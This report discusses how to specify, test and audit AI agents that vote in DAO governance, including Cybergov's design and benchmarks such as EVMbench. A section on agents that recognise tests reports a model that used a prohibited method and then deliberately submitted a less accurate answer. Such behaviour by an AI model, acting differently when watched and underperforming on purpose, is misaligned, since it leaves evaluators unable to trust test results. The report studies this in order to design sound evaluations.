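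### Judging the plan and judging the team

A grant application can describe an excellent project that the applicants will never finish. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes AI agents that represent groups of stakeholders, score an application criterion by criterion and give the applicant feedback. This is a good way to find weaknesses in a plan, but applicants can use the feedback to improve their wording without becoming any more capable. Evidence about whether the team will finish the project has to come from elsewhere, such as the milestones it completed on earlier grants and its other commitments.

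A specification should require separate estimates of whether a plan would work if carried out and whether the team will deliver it. Suppose a $60,000 grant would produce $100,000 of benefits if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. A wrong yes loses $60,000 and a wrong no forgoes a net gain of $40,000, so the agent should vote yes only if success is more than 60% likely. An agent that judges only the plan and gives it a 90% chance of working will vote yes. But if the team has only a 50% chance of delivering the plan, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the agent should vote no.

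The same distinction applies to collateral. Members voting on rsETH had good evidence about the token's price but much less about how Kelp ran its bridge.

### When the agent must abstain

An agent that votes on everything will sometimes be guessing. In *Habermolt* (2026), an agent working on its own joins only those discussions for which it judges its memory of the user to be sufficient. This is a sensible rule, but it relies on the agent to recognise its own ignorance. A DAO can add conditions that somebody else can check. The agent should abstain when:

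- it cannot decode the payload, or essential data is missing or out of date;
- the result depends on something that no reviewer has examined;
- the vote turns on a preference that the principal has never expressed;
- the proposal affects its operator's income or its own voting power;
- the proposal contains hidden instructions addressed to AI systems.

The specification must also define abstaining. Where "abstain" votes count towards the quorum, as on Arbitrum, they can help a proposal pass, so an agent that cannot judge a proposal should submit nothing and alert a person while there is still time to vote.

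### A one-page specification

Imagine a DAO that funds small projects and runs a lending service. Its specification might look like this, with illustrative figures.

| | Grants | Collateral limits |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Requests of up to $100,000 | New loan limits for assets the DAO already accepts |
| Information | Application, forum thread, the team's past grants | Payload, risk reviews, market data less than a day old |
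| Whose judgement | Holders rank the goals; the agent judges price and delivery | Holders set the largest acceptable loss; the agent judges the risk |
| Right vote | Majority of three reviewers who apply the holders' ranking and have not seen the outcome | Majority of three reviewers who together cover the market, the code and the asset's issuer |
| Later check | Milestones met after six months | Losses and revenue after twelve months |
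| Cost of a wrong yes | $60,000 | $9 million |
| Cost of a wrong no | $40,000 | $1 million |
| Confidence needed for yes | 60% | 90% |
| Must abstain | Unclear budget, or a link to the operator | Unreadable payload, or an unreviewed issuer or bridge |
| Pass mark | 85% of votes right | Yes to at most 5% of unsound proposals and at least 80% of sound ones |
| Most abstentions allowed | 20% of test proposals | 20% of test proposals |

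The limit on abstentions prevents an agent from passing by voting only on easy proposals. The collateral pass mark counts the two errors separately because an agent that approved everything could get a high overall score if most of the test proposals were sound.

One example for the collateral column is a change that Aave was weighing in September 2026. *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips* (Wright, 2026) reports that the change would raise the loan limit on two Bitcoin-backed tokens to 81%. For somebody who had borrowed the maximum, the price fall needed to trigger a forced sale would shrink from 6.4% to 4.7%. The agent should be able to reproduce the 4.7% figure. If forced sales begin when a loan reaches 85% of the collateral's value, for instance, the cushion is 1 − 81/85, or 4.7%. The agent then has to estimate how often Bitcoin falls that far before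 anyone can sell the collateral, and compare the likely losses with the extra revenue. It also needs a review of the companies that hold the Bitcoin behind the tokens, and must abstain without one, however good the price data looks.

The same rule would have stopped the agent from voting yes on rsETH, but a rule about bridges is easy to write after one has failed. It would also make the agent abstain on many tokens whose bridges never fail. If these abstentions took the agent over the 20% limit, the DAO would have to pay for more reviews or remove those tokens from the agent's scope.

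## Recording exactly which agent is being tested

A DAO can test an agent against a specification, but the result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, data, tools and memory that was tested.

If the operator changes any of these parts, the agent's overall score can stay the same even though its votes change. Suppose an old and a new version each vote correctly on 170 of 200 test proposals, or 85%, and never get the same proposal wrong. They would then vote differently on 60 of the 200. A holder who chose the old version because it was strict about budgets could end up with one that is lax about budgets and better at something else.

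Comparing the two versions vote by vote is more informative than comparing their scores. The assessor should also run the old version twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the old version's two runs differ on 4% of proposals, and the old and new versions differ on 5%, the update has probably changed little. If the old and new versions differ on 20%, the new version needs a full examination, even if its score has gone up.

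### What to freeze and when to retest

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address to link the operator, the model or software version, the wallet's authority, the tasks the agent may perform and evidence of its past behaviour. A delegate's record also needs to include the instructions and data used for each vote.

| Part | What to record | What should trigger a retest |
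|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, settings such as randomness | Any change: repeat the full test |
| Instructions | The complete text | Any change in wording: repeat the full test |
| Data feed | Sources, cleaning steps, the exact text supplied for each vote | A new, missing or reformatted source: test the classes of proposal that use it |
| Memory | A saved copy from the day of the test | A set number of votes, or any bulk addition |
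| Tools | Versions and sample outputs | An update or replacement: test proposals that need the tool |
| Voting rule | How the model's output becomes a vote | A new rule: recount the stored outputs |
| Account and operator | Addresses, permissions, who controls them | A new key: cast a trial vote. A new operator: check for conflicts of interest |

An agent's memory changes even when nobody updates the agent. An agent that remembers fifty grant applications may treat the fifty-first differently from the first. The assessor can restore the saved copy before each test run, but the live agent will keep diverging from that copy, so it needs periodic retesting even if its operator has changed nothing.

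A model provider may also alter a model without changing its name. The DAO can watch for this by giving the agent the same 20 proposals every week, chosen because the agent voted consistently on them in many repeated tests. If a hidden update reverses 10% of the agent's votes, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of these 20 votes will change (1 − 0.9²⁰).

### How Cybergov records its votes

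Cybergov, an AI delegate on the Polkadot blockchain, shows how much of this one person can do cheaply. Its developer, Karim Jedda, who posts as Karim, built it in 10 to 15 hours and runs it on low-cost servers. The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, lent it voting power through a programme for delegates. Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* lists 12 delegates in the programme's fifth cohort, which ran from September 1, 2025 to January 15, 2026.

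Karim's application, *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*, describes Cybergov, which uses three language models that receive the same data but follow different directives. Balthazar prioritises Polkadot's strategic growth, Caspar its treasury and developer activity in the short to medium term, and Melchior its security and decentralisation. Cybergov votes "aye" or "nay" only if at least two of the three agree, partly in the hope that three models will be right more often than one. Otherwise it abstains. It should also abstain when a proposal is ambiguous, too complex or outside its scope.

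Karim's later write-up, *Cybergov V0*, explains how the system gets from a proposal to a vote:

1. A program checks for new proposals every hour and downloads the text. A language model with neutral instructions then answers some simple questions about it, to help prepare the material for the vote.
2. A server belonging to GitHub, a website for sharing code, fetches the voting program and the prepared text, and queries the three models. Anyone can look at the log of this run.
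3. The program computes a hash of each input and output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash.
4. It records these hashes and the code version in a file called a manifest, then hashes the manifest.
5. Cybergov sends its vote to the blockchain together with the manifest's hash, and posts the models' reasons as a public comment.

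An outsider can check the published manifest against the hash on the blockchain, then check every other file against the manifest. If Karim later replaced an embarrassing answer with a better one, the hashes would no longer match.

Karim says that he could still forge the inputs, but that he has no incentive to and would be noticed. He would be noticed only if somebody compared the text given to the models with an independent copy of the proposal. This may be difficult, because authors can edit proposals after submitting them, and many proposals rely on linked documents that change or disappear. Karim designed Cybergov to abstain when a proposal relies heavily on linked documents.

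An operator could also run the models repeatedly and publish only the result they liked. If the panel approved a proposal in 30% of runs, five attempts would produce at least one approval 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). GitHub numbers its public runs in order, so Karim argues that consecutive numbers suggest nobody did this. But the numbers don't cover private runs, so an operator could privately test several versions of the prepared text and then make a single public run with the most favourable one. Repeated public runs can also be innocent, since Karim lets people request a new vote after a mistake. A DAO that copies this design should make the operator explain each repeat and keep the results of every run.

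Cybergov also shows why the record has to describe the agent that actually votes. Karim planned to store the evidence on IPFS, a file-sharing network in which a file's address depends on its contents, but used an ordinary file store instead. Two of the directives also seem to have been swapped. In trial votes on a test network, posted under *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot’s Treasury*, Melchior's goal is for Polkadot to thrive and Caspar's is for it to outlive everyone, but the application assigned these goals the other way round.

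Those trial comments are about an AI governance tool with no request for funds, but the proposal on the page is about investing treasury money. This was only a trial, and the software may simply have posted them to the wrong page. All the hashes could still be correct, because they show only that the files are unchanged, not that the comments are on the right page. To find out what the models were given, a reader would have to open the input file, which Cybergov links to along with each model's answer.

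### What an outsider can check on referendum 1714

Referendum 1714 on Polkadot contained faulty instructions. Its author, the account 15aP...pV57, called it *Faulty pre-image, sorry! Please disregard* and directed voters to proposal 1715 instead. "Pre-image" is Polkadot's term for the full instructions that a referendum would carry out.

All three Cybergov models abstained, and CYBERGOV's comment, *CYBERGOV V0*, gives their reasons. Balthazar found no strategic value or risk to assess. Melchior described the referendum as a placeholder with no plan to evaluate, and Caspar called it a correction notice. Somebody with no technical knowledge can compare these answers with the author's message to check that the models interpreted it correctly, and can also see that the panel followed its own voting rule.

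Melchior's and Caspar's explanations also include the claim that the referendum requested no money. The author's short message doesn't mention an amount, so the claim either came from other data or was an assumption. The file of inputs should show which, so it is more useful here than the explanations.

Abstaining was defensible, though a "no" is arguably the safer response to a faulty payload, and one commenter voted against the referendum "as requested by the proposer". The abstention did not affect the result, because voters rejected the referendum by about 30.7 million DOT (Polkadot's token) to 10. The case is also a weak test of competence, since an agent that always abstained would have cast the same vote.

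Harder votes would be more informative, but there appears to be no published tally of how Cybergov voted across the cohort or how its choices turned out. Subsquare marks the cohort as closed and lists no later one. Polkassembly, the website that carried the comment on referendum 1714, is now a read-only archive. A DAO should keep its own copies of the evidence, because the hash on the blockchain can confirm that a surviving file is genuine but can't restore a lost one.

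### Proving which model ran

Cybergov's log can show that a program requested a particular model, but the model runs elsewhere. In the application, Karim planned to use OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Neither the log nor the hashes prove that the company that received the request ran the requested model.

One stronger method is secure hardware, which runs a program in an isolated part of a processor and signs a statement of what it ran. Another is a challenge system, in which everyone accepts a result unless somebody disputes it before a deadline. A third is a cryptographic proof, which lets anyone check that a stated model produced a stated output without running the model again or seeing its internal numbers.

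| Method | Cost | Whom or what the DAO must trust | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Low: ordinary servers and a few hours' work | The log's host and the model provider | That the provider ran the model it named |
| Secure hardware | Moderate: special chips and some loss of speed | The chip's manufacturer | That nobody has broken the chip's protection |
| Challenge system | Moderate: a waiting period and people to recheck results | At least one honest challenger | Any result that nobody rechecked |
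| Cryptographic proof | Very high: minutes or hours of extra computing | The mathematics and the software that implements it | That the input was true and complete |

Xia and colleagues report that one system took just under 15 minutes to prove a full run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Another system took 150 seconds per token, or word fragment, for a model with 8 billion. They consider this far too slow for agents that have to respond in under a second. But DAO votes last for days. At 150 seconds per token, proving a 500-token explanation would take about 21 hours, well within Arbitrum's 14-day voting period, although it could take longer if the proposal is long.

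Model size and access are probably bigger obstacles for a DAO. These models are small by current standards. Only someone who has a model's parameters can produce the proof, so an operator who rents a private model needs its provider to cooperate. The challenge approach has worked with a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary PCs, but challengers also need a copy of the model. Secure hardware handles larger models and is the most common choice in industry, although researchers have found ways to attack Intel's version. Xia and colleagues conclude that no current method gives strong enough guarantees for language models making high-stakes decisions on their own. Public logs seem adequate for an agent with little voting power, and secure hardware is worth adding as the agent's voting power grows.

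Even a perfect proof would not show that the agent had voted well. Xia and colleagues define a sound check *V* as one that meets the condition

$$V(t, \pi) = \text{accept} \implies \text{output}(t) = \text{claimed}(t)$$

where *t* is a transaction, such as a vote, and *π* is the proof attached to it. The condition concerns only whether the output is the one claimed. An agent that approves a fraudulent grant can attach a valid proof to its vote. Karim admits that Cybergov's first version judges whether a proposal looks good, rather than whether the team has a chance of delivering it, and better proof of which model ran would not fix that.

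Bad data can also pass through a secure system. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes three agents that a researcher named Wisdom sealed inside secure hardware, so that each had to commit to a forecast before seeing the others'. The demonstration more or less worked, but Wisdom is still working on how to handle someone corrupting the data that all three agents read.

### Public registries of agents

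Ethereum developers are trying to standardise how agents identify themselves and collect evidence of good work. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries for identities, user feedback and independent checks, respectively. Its page marks the standard as a draft, though the first two registries have been in use on Ethereum since January 2026.

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each agent is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can update the file describing it. An agent could therefore get a new owner, model and prompt while keeping its identity number. A DAO that uses the registry should attach each test result to a hash of the agent's full configuration as well as to its number. In a companion draft to *ERC-8004*, Ferrão (2026) proposes that agents declare every blockchain data source they read, which would help with recording the data feed.

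So far the registries contain little evidence that a DAO could use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fake accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
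| Rated agents with no valid feedback once those reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains, so a high rating in the registry is no reason to trust a delegate.

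A DAO's assessors would want the validation registry most, because they could use it to publish test results. In the 2025 draft, a validator scores a piece of work from 0 to 100 and links the score to a hash of the evidence. But Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry running on the three main networks.

Another difficulty is that validators who recheck work by running it again may get different results. One developer objected in the forum thread *ERC-8004* that an agent's later outputs will not match the ones that earned its rating. Karim warns that results may not be perfectly reproducible across different hardware. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and an assessor should test the agent on each proposal several times and publish how often it gave each answer.

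Two more drafts appeared in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*. ERC-8436 sets out how groups of people, agents and programs could record their policies, ballots, results and appeals. ERC-8444 would help agents find skills, tasks and other agents' identities on the blockchain. Neither is an adopted standard. ERC-8436 could give a DAO a more orderly record of an agent's votes, but somebody would still have to judge those votes.

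### Agents that recognise a test

A well-documented agent may still behave differently in a test than in a real vote, because language models can sometimes recognise a test. Free Systems reports that Anthropic's tools found signs of this in about 29% of evaluation transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. In one test, the model obtained an answer by a prohibited method, reasoned that its answer should not be too accurate, and submitted a less accurate one. Free Systems also studies how models make voting recommendations, and its own agents sometimes detect tests.

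A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily answer differently, and the 29% figure comes from one model in tests that may be very different from a DAO vote. Jessica Persano, a Free Systems researcher, is running an experiment to see whether models behave differently when told that people will log, publish and review their reasoning. In the meantime, a DAO has good reason to be careful, because an agent that checks budgets thoroughly only when it recognises a test could pass and then vote badly.

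Tests often contain obvious clues that they are tests, such as invented project names, missing forum discussions or 200 proposals arriving in one afternoon. An assessor can remove some of these clues by sending test proposals through the agent's normal data feed at a normal pace. Better still, the assessor can include real proposals without announcing which will count towards the assessment. This also makes it harder for an operator to switch to a stronger model for the test.

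The assessor could, for example, choose ten of the next 40 live proposals at random, by their position in the queue. Publishing a hash of the list beforehand and the list itself afterwards would show that the assessor hadn't picked the cases after seeing the votes. The assessor would need to add a long random string to the list before hashing it, because otherwise an operator could find the list by hashing all 848 million possible lists. If the agent has no voting power yet, the assessor can use shadow voting, recording the agent's votes on live proposals without counting them, as long as the agent receives those proposals in the usual way.

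Live proposals arrive slowly and few will contain a disastrous flaw, so a DAO still needs ordinary tests. An agent could score lower on live proposals than on tests just because the live proposals were harder. To check this, the assessor can give a fresh copy of the agent the same live proposals on the same day, presented as an exam. If its votes change more than they do between ordinary repeat runs, the agent is probably reacting to the exam, and its earlier test scores are less reliable.

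## Testing knowledge with flawed and sound proposals

An exam for an AI delegate should mix flawed proposals with sound ones. The most realistic flaws to copy are those that real voters missed.

### The bug that Compound's voters approved

In 2021 the lending service Compound was rewarding users with its own token, COMP. Each market (the pool for one asset) had a single reward rate for both lenders and borrowers. In *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, the developer Tyler Loewen proposed separate rates for the two groups and fixes for several bugs. This became Proposal 62, and voters approved it by 729,781 to 0.

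According to Compound (2021), the upgrade took effect on September 29 and let some users claim far more COMP than they were owed. Two weeks later, users had returned 163,000 wrongly claimed COMP, about 200,000 was still outstanding, and another 130,000 had been exposed to wrongful claims. The total of 493,000 COMP fits the founder's statement, reported by ForkLog, that 490,000 COMP (about $161.7 million) was at risk. Press reports from October 1 put the payout lower, from about $50 million in Scott's *Compound Finance Suffers Bug Leading To ~$50M Token Distribution* (2021) to more than $90 million in Morris's *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users* (2021).

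The cause was a comparison that missed one case, as BlockSec's *The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) explains. Compound keeps a running total of the rewards each market has paid per unit deposited. It also keeps a marker for each account, showing the total when that account last received rewards. The account is then owed

$$\text{reward} = (M - A) \times B$$

where *M* is the market's running total, *A* is the account's marker and *B* is its balance. The running total starts at a fixed value, 10³⁶ in the code, which we can call 1. An account without a marker has *A* = 0, so the program must first set *A* to 1. Otherwise it would pay the user for the starting value itself.

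The program made this correction only when *M* was greater than 1. In six markets the total had never been started, and the upgrade set it to 1. Some accounts that had deposited earlier therefore kept *A* = 0, and the program calculated their reward as (1 − 0) × *B* instead of (1 − 1) × *B*, which is zero. BlockSec found one account that collected about 4,467 COMP in a single transaction, worth about $1.3 million at the time.

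Loewen's text gave competent readers a clue by mentioning that the upgrade would set all the missing totals to the starting value. With the code open, a reader could have asked what would happen to existing depositors in those markets, worked through the formula with *M* = 1 and *A* = 0, and asked to see that case tested. Loewen wrote that the changes had run on a test network for nearly a month and that "everything is working as expected". But the code history in GitHub's *Split Test Case* shows that developers added a test of how the upgrade would affect a variety of accounts only after the bug appeared.

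The rushed response is also a good model for a test item. Within hours, another developer wrote Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards temporarily. Voters backed it by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author cancelled it because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. An agent that approves anything labelled an emergency fix would fail a test based on this proposal.

### The extra function in a Tornado Cash proposal

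Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. On May 20, 2023, its DAO approved an upgrade that its author had described as the same as an earlier one. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), citing the security researcher Samczsun, reports that the author had added a function. According to Samczsun, quoted in Unchained, the attacker used this function, emergencyStop, to change the proposal's logic after the vote. The attacker then gave themselves 1.2 million votes, enough to control the DAO.

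The attacker took 483,000 of the DAO's TORN tokens, swapped most of them for $890,000 of ether and kept 39,000 TORN worth $160,000, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023). The total, about $1.05 million, is close to White's estimate of $1.1 million. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, valued the stolen tokens at about $2.17 million, or $4.50 each, but the attacker got only about $2 for each token sold. The attacker later proposed handing control back, and the DAO accepted by 517,000 votes to none.

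This proposal was easier to check than Compound's. Its author claimed that it matched an earlier one, so a reader could have compared the two programs. A member who can't read code could have used a comparison tool to find the extra function, then asked a developer what it was for and whether anyone could change the payload after the vote.

That comparison would not have caught the Compound bug, because Loewen described the intended changes honestly but the code contained a mistake. To find it, a reviewer had to follow the calculation for a particular kind of account. An exam needs to include both deceptive proposals and honest mistakes, since an agent may be good at spotting one and poor at spotting the other.

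### What the exam contains

The exam can start with simple questions and build up to complete proposals.

| Part | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | On Arbitrum, do "abstain" votes count towards the quorum? | Yes |
| Calculations | A payload pays borrowers 10¹⁸ units per block. A token contains 10¹⁸ units, and a new block appears every 12 seconds. How many tokens will borrowers receive in a year? | 1 × 7,200 × 365 = 2,628,000 |
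| Text and payload | The text promises a team 50,000 tokens in four instalments. The payload sends all 50,000 at once. | The payment schedule does not match |
| Whole proposals | A proposal would open a savings pool. Its payload accidentally gives early members a year's rewards on the first day. | Vote no and identify the faulty payment |

Factual questions are quick to write and mark. *DMind Benchmark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring rule for multiple-choice questions that a DAO could copy. A model gets three points for choosing all the correct options, one point for choosing only some of them, and nothing if it includes a wrong one. This discourages guessing, but an agent that knows the quorum rule may still fail to notice a proposal that would change it.

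The calculation in the table comes from an example in Loewen's text, in which one call sets the lenders' reward at zero and the borrowers' at one COMP per block. Compound's developers once mixed up the two rates in their code and had to correct them, so swapping the two numbers would make a realistic planted flaw.

A test that has an agent compare a proposal's text with its payload should include some harmless differences, such as a renamed variable or a payment rounded to the nearest token. Otherwise, an agent that reports every difference would get full marks, even though it would send members too many warnings.

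The assessor should run the whole proposals through the agent's complete voting system. Each flawed proposal should contain only one planted flaw, and the agent should give its vote and main reason. A "no" on a flawed proposal counts as a detection only if the reason identifies the flaw. Otherwise, an agent that rejected the savings pool because of its name would get credit for catching the payment error.

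Grant proposals need planted flaws too. The budget might count one developer's salary twice, or the team might ask for money to build something that an earlier grant already paid for. Most delegates will probably see flaws like these more often than attempts to steal the treasury.

The DAO should report a separate score for each part, which can show where the agent goes wrong. Suppose the agent finds nine out of ten mismatches when asked to compare texts with payloads, but only four out of ten similar mismatches in whole proposals. It can make the comparison but often doesn't unless asked, and the operator may be able to fix that by changing its instructions.

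### Writing and checking the answer key

An incorrect answer key can penalise an agent for being right. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of EVMbench, a test of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit. One supposedly let a trader cancel an order twice and get two refunds, so an agent would have lost a point for correctly calling that code safe. The second cancellation would have failed because the first erased the trader's address from the order, and the program did not cancel orders without one.

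Using a language model to write the flaws makes it easy to produce many items, but not necessarily many different ones. *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta's Llama 3 generated 997 flawed contracts. Only 193 remained after the researchers removed exact duplicates, and they still had to check whether the planted flaws worked. A model can be useful for drafting items, but a DAO should have specialists check each one. For example:

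1. A specialist writes a sound proposal in the DAO's usual format.
2. The specialist makes a second version with one flaw, and records where it is, what harm it would do and how a reader could find it.
3. Another specialist reviews both versions without seeing these notes, using only the information the agent will get. If they find an accidental flaw, the writer fixes it. If they miss the planted one, the writer checks whether the item is unfair or just difficult.
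4. For proposals that run code, somebody executes both payloads on a private copy of the blockchain. The flawed one should cause the recorded harm, and the sound one should not.
5. The assessor uses only one version in each exam, so that the agent cannot find the flaw by comparing the two.

The operator should have no part in writing or marking the exam. Specialists should declare any stake in the operator or its competitors, and markers should not know which agent gave which answer. For whole proposals, markers need to judge only whether the agent voted correctly and whether its main reason identifies the planted flaw.

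A language model can do some of this marking. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested three models as markers on 120 slightly altered but correct findings and 120 incorrect ones. All three accepted every correct finding. GPT-5 also accepted three incorrect ones, and the two newer models accepted one each. When text was added to the incorrect findings claiming that they matched the answer key, GPT-5 accepted four. These error rates are low enough for a first round of marking, but a person should check any answer that could decide whether an agent passes.

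### Keeping the exam secret and fresh

The Compound and Tornado Cash proposals are good templates for test items, but they would make poor test items because journalists and security firms have written about both. A model may have learned the answer from its training data or may be able to look it up. Because of this contamination, an agent that rejects Proposal 62 may only be repeating a news story.

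A DAO can check for this by turning off the agent's search tools, giving it only the title of an old proposal and asking what happened. If the agent describes the bug, the proposal is useless as a test. If it doesn't, the answer may still be in its training data, so the check can't prove that the agent hasn't seen it.

Changing the names is not enough either, because a model may recognise the code. A better variant of the Compound bug might involve a club that awards loyalty points, with a starting total of 500, new code and the faulty comparison in a different function. For Tornado Cash, the writer could invent a grant contract described as identical to last year's, then add a function that lets the recipient raise the payment after the vote. The agent can still use its knowledge of common bugs, as a human expert would, but it has to find the flaw in each proposal itself.

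Contamination is a serious concern for published tests. OpenZeppelin points out that EVMbench mostly uses public audits from 2024 and 2025, while some of the models it tested were trained on data up to May or August 2025. Turning off web access during the test does not remove what a model learned in training.

Peng and colleagues addressed this by collecting 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, found 65% of the flaws in the attacks it completed, compared with 47.5% in EVMbench. The new cases each contained one flaw and may have been easier, so the higher score doesn't rule out an effect from contamination. Another agent's score fell from 37.5% to 30%, and it went from second place on the old cases to last on the new ones.

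Huang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of memorisation by training three models on all the questions and answers in their benchmark. The models' scores rose by less than one point, which the researchers took as evidence that memorisation does not help much. I am cautious about this conclusion because they used a light form of training that may not have taught the models the answers, and a model could learn more from reading about the same incident many times in its original training.

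The safest approach is to keep the items private until after the exam. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar approach at NIST, the US standards agency, whose evaluation programme uses blind test data. But running an exam can reveal the items, because an agent that uses a rented model sends each one to the model's provider. The DAO should check whether the provider keeps the items or trains on them, and treat used items as no longer secret.

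After each exam, the DAO could publish its items so that members can check whether they were fair, then replace them before the next exam. Some replacements can come from recent failures elsewhere. *CryptoBench* (2025), a test of cryptocurrency analysis, also uses changing tasks because market data and online discussions quickly go out of date.

### What existing benchmarks measure

NIST's draft guidance, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, covers three stages: deciding what a test is for and choosing a suitable benchmark, running the benchmark, and analysing and reporting the results. The first stage is especially important for a DAO because the best-known tests in this field measure general knowledge or the ability to audit code, not how well an agent votes.

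*DMind Benchmark*, the broadest of these tests, contains 3,543 questions about blockchains and their uses, including DAOs, lending and security. Five specialists, each with more than eight years' experience, helped write them. Huang and colleagues tested 31 models without tools, then five agents with web search and other tools. The agents' average scores varied considerably between subjects.

| Subject | Average of five agents (out of 100) | Best agent |
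|---|---|---|
| Blockchain fundamentals | 92.1 | 95.6 |
| Smart contracts | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| Decentralised finance | 83.6 | 87.1 |
| DAOs | 79.4 | 82.9 |
| Security | 74.2 | 79.5 |
| Token economics | 73.5 | 76.9 |

The agents were weakest at working out how people would respond to incentives and how an attacker could exploit a system. Both skills matter in voting, so holders could trust an agent too much because of its high overall score. The score also depends partly on following the required answer format. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored slightly higher at its medium reasoning setting than at its high one, and the researchers suggest this was because shorter answers led to fewer formatting errors.

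OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test of a narrower skill, in which agents search real code for serious flaws that human auditors have already found. Peng and colleagues repeated the test with 26 combinations of model and agent software. The best combination found 57 of 120 flaws. Changing only the software around a model altered its score by up to five percentage points, which is another reason to test the whole delegate. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of AI institutes, likewise lists the surrounding software, the agent's reliability and the test environment as extra considerations in evaluating agents.

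In the 22 recent attacks, nearly all the agents found the same six flaws, mostly simple errors in one function. None found four others, including one in which an attacker abused a treasury's spending permissions. In an older case, Claude Opus 4.6 described a component as secure when it contained one of the test's target flaws. A DAO therefore shouldn't treat a clean report from an agent as proof that a payload is safe.

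Specialised tools may do better. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) reports that the company's own auditing tool found 67% of the flaws, compared with 47% for Claude Opus. Newer general models are probably better too. OpenAI reports that the best score for carrying out attacks in EVMbench rose from 33.3% to 71.0% in about six months, so a DAO should test the model it plans to use instead of relying on an old ranking.

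More seriously, EVMbench does not penalise false alarms. If an agent reports a problem that human auditors didn't, the test cannot reliably distinguish a new discovery from a mistake. An agent could therefore raise its score by reporting everything that looks even slightly suspicious. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports 20 problems, only three of them real, and creates more work than it saves.

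In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) asked models to look for nine types of flaw in 142 contracts, and counted false alarms as well as correct detections. They scored the models using Youden's *J*, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* |
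|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 36% | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 75% | 33% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 | 83% | 55% | 0.28 |
| RWKV-7 | 30% | 15% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 29% | 19% | 0.10 |

These models are old or small, and the researchers deliberately left out models designed for step-by-step reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best current agents would perform. But they show that a detection rate can be misleading on its own. Gemma 3 detected every denial-of-service flaw, but also reported this flaw in 91% of the contracts that did not have it.

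Every contract in this experiment contained a flaw, so a false alarm meant reporting the wrong type of flaw, not flagging a sound contract. Because a delegate will mostly see sound proposals, its exam has to include many of them.

Benchmarks also tend to specify what an agent should look for. An auditor knows it is looking for bugs, while a delegate receives a proposal from somebody trying to persuade it to vote yes. The delegate may also have to judge whether a grant is worth the price, whether the team will deliver, and whether the principal would accept the risk. None of these benchmarks tests all of this, and a good summary of the code doesn't show that an agent can do it. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) reports that models could write plausible summaries of smart contracts without the detailed understanding that an audit requires, and that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often rated minor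 problems as serious.

### Scoring detections and false alarms

Suppose an agent takes an exam with 10 flawed and 30 sound proposals. It flags eight of the flawed ones for the right reasons and wrongly flags six of the sound ones. Its detection rate is 80%, its false-alarm rate is 20%, and its *J* is 0.6.

With so few proposals, these rates are uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard calculation, gives a 95% range of roughly 49% to 94% for detection and 10% to 37% for false alarms. The agent might catch almost every flaw of this kind, or only half. Even these simple ranges are far more informative than "80%" alone. For a large exam, it is worth using the more advanced statistical models that NIST describes in a companion report, AI 800-3, which can also estimate how difficult each question is.

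The exam also has a much higher proportion of flawed proposals than the agent would see in real life. If 2% of live proposals are flawed, the agent's results on 1,000 of them would look like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of its 212 alarms, or about 7.5%, would be right. More generally, if *b* is the proportion of proposals that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are right is

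$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

If 10% of code upgrades were flawed, for example, about 31% of the agent's alarms would be right. If 2% were flawed, the agent would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 20% to about 1.6% for half its alarms to be right.

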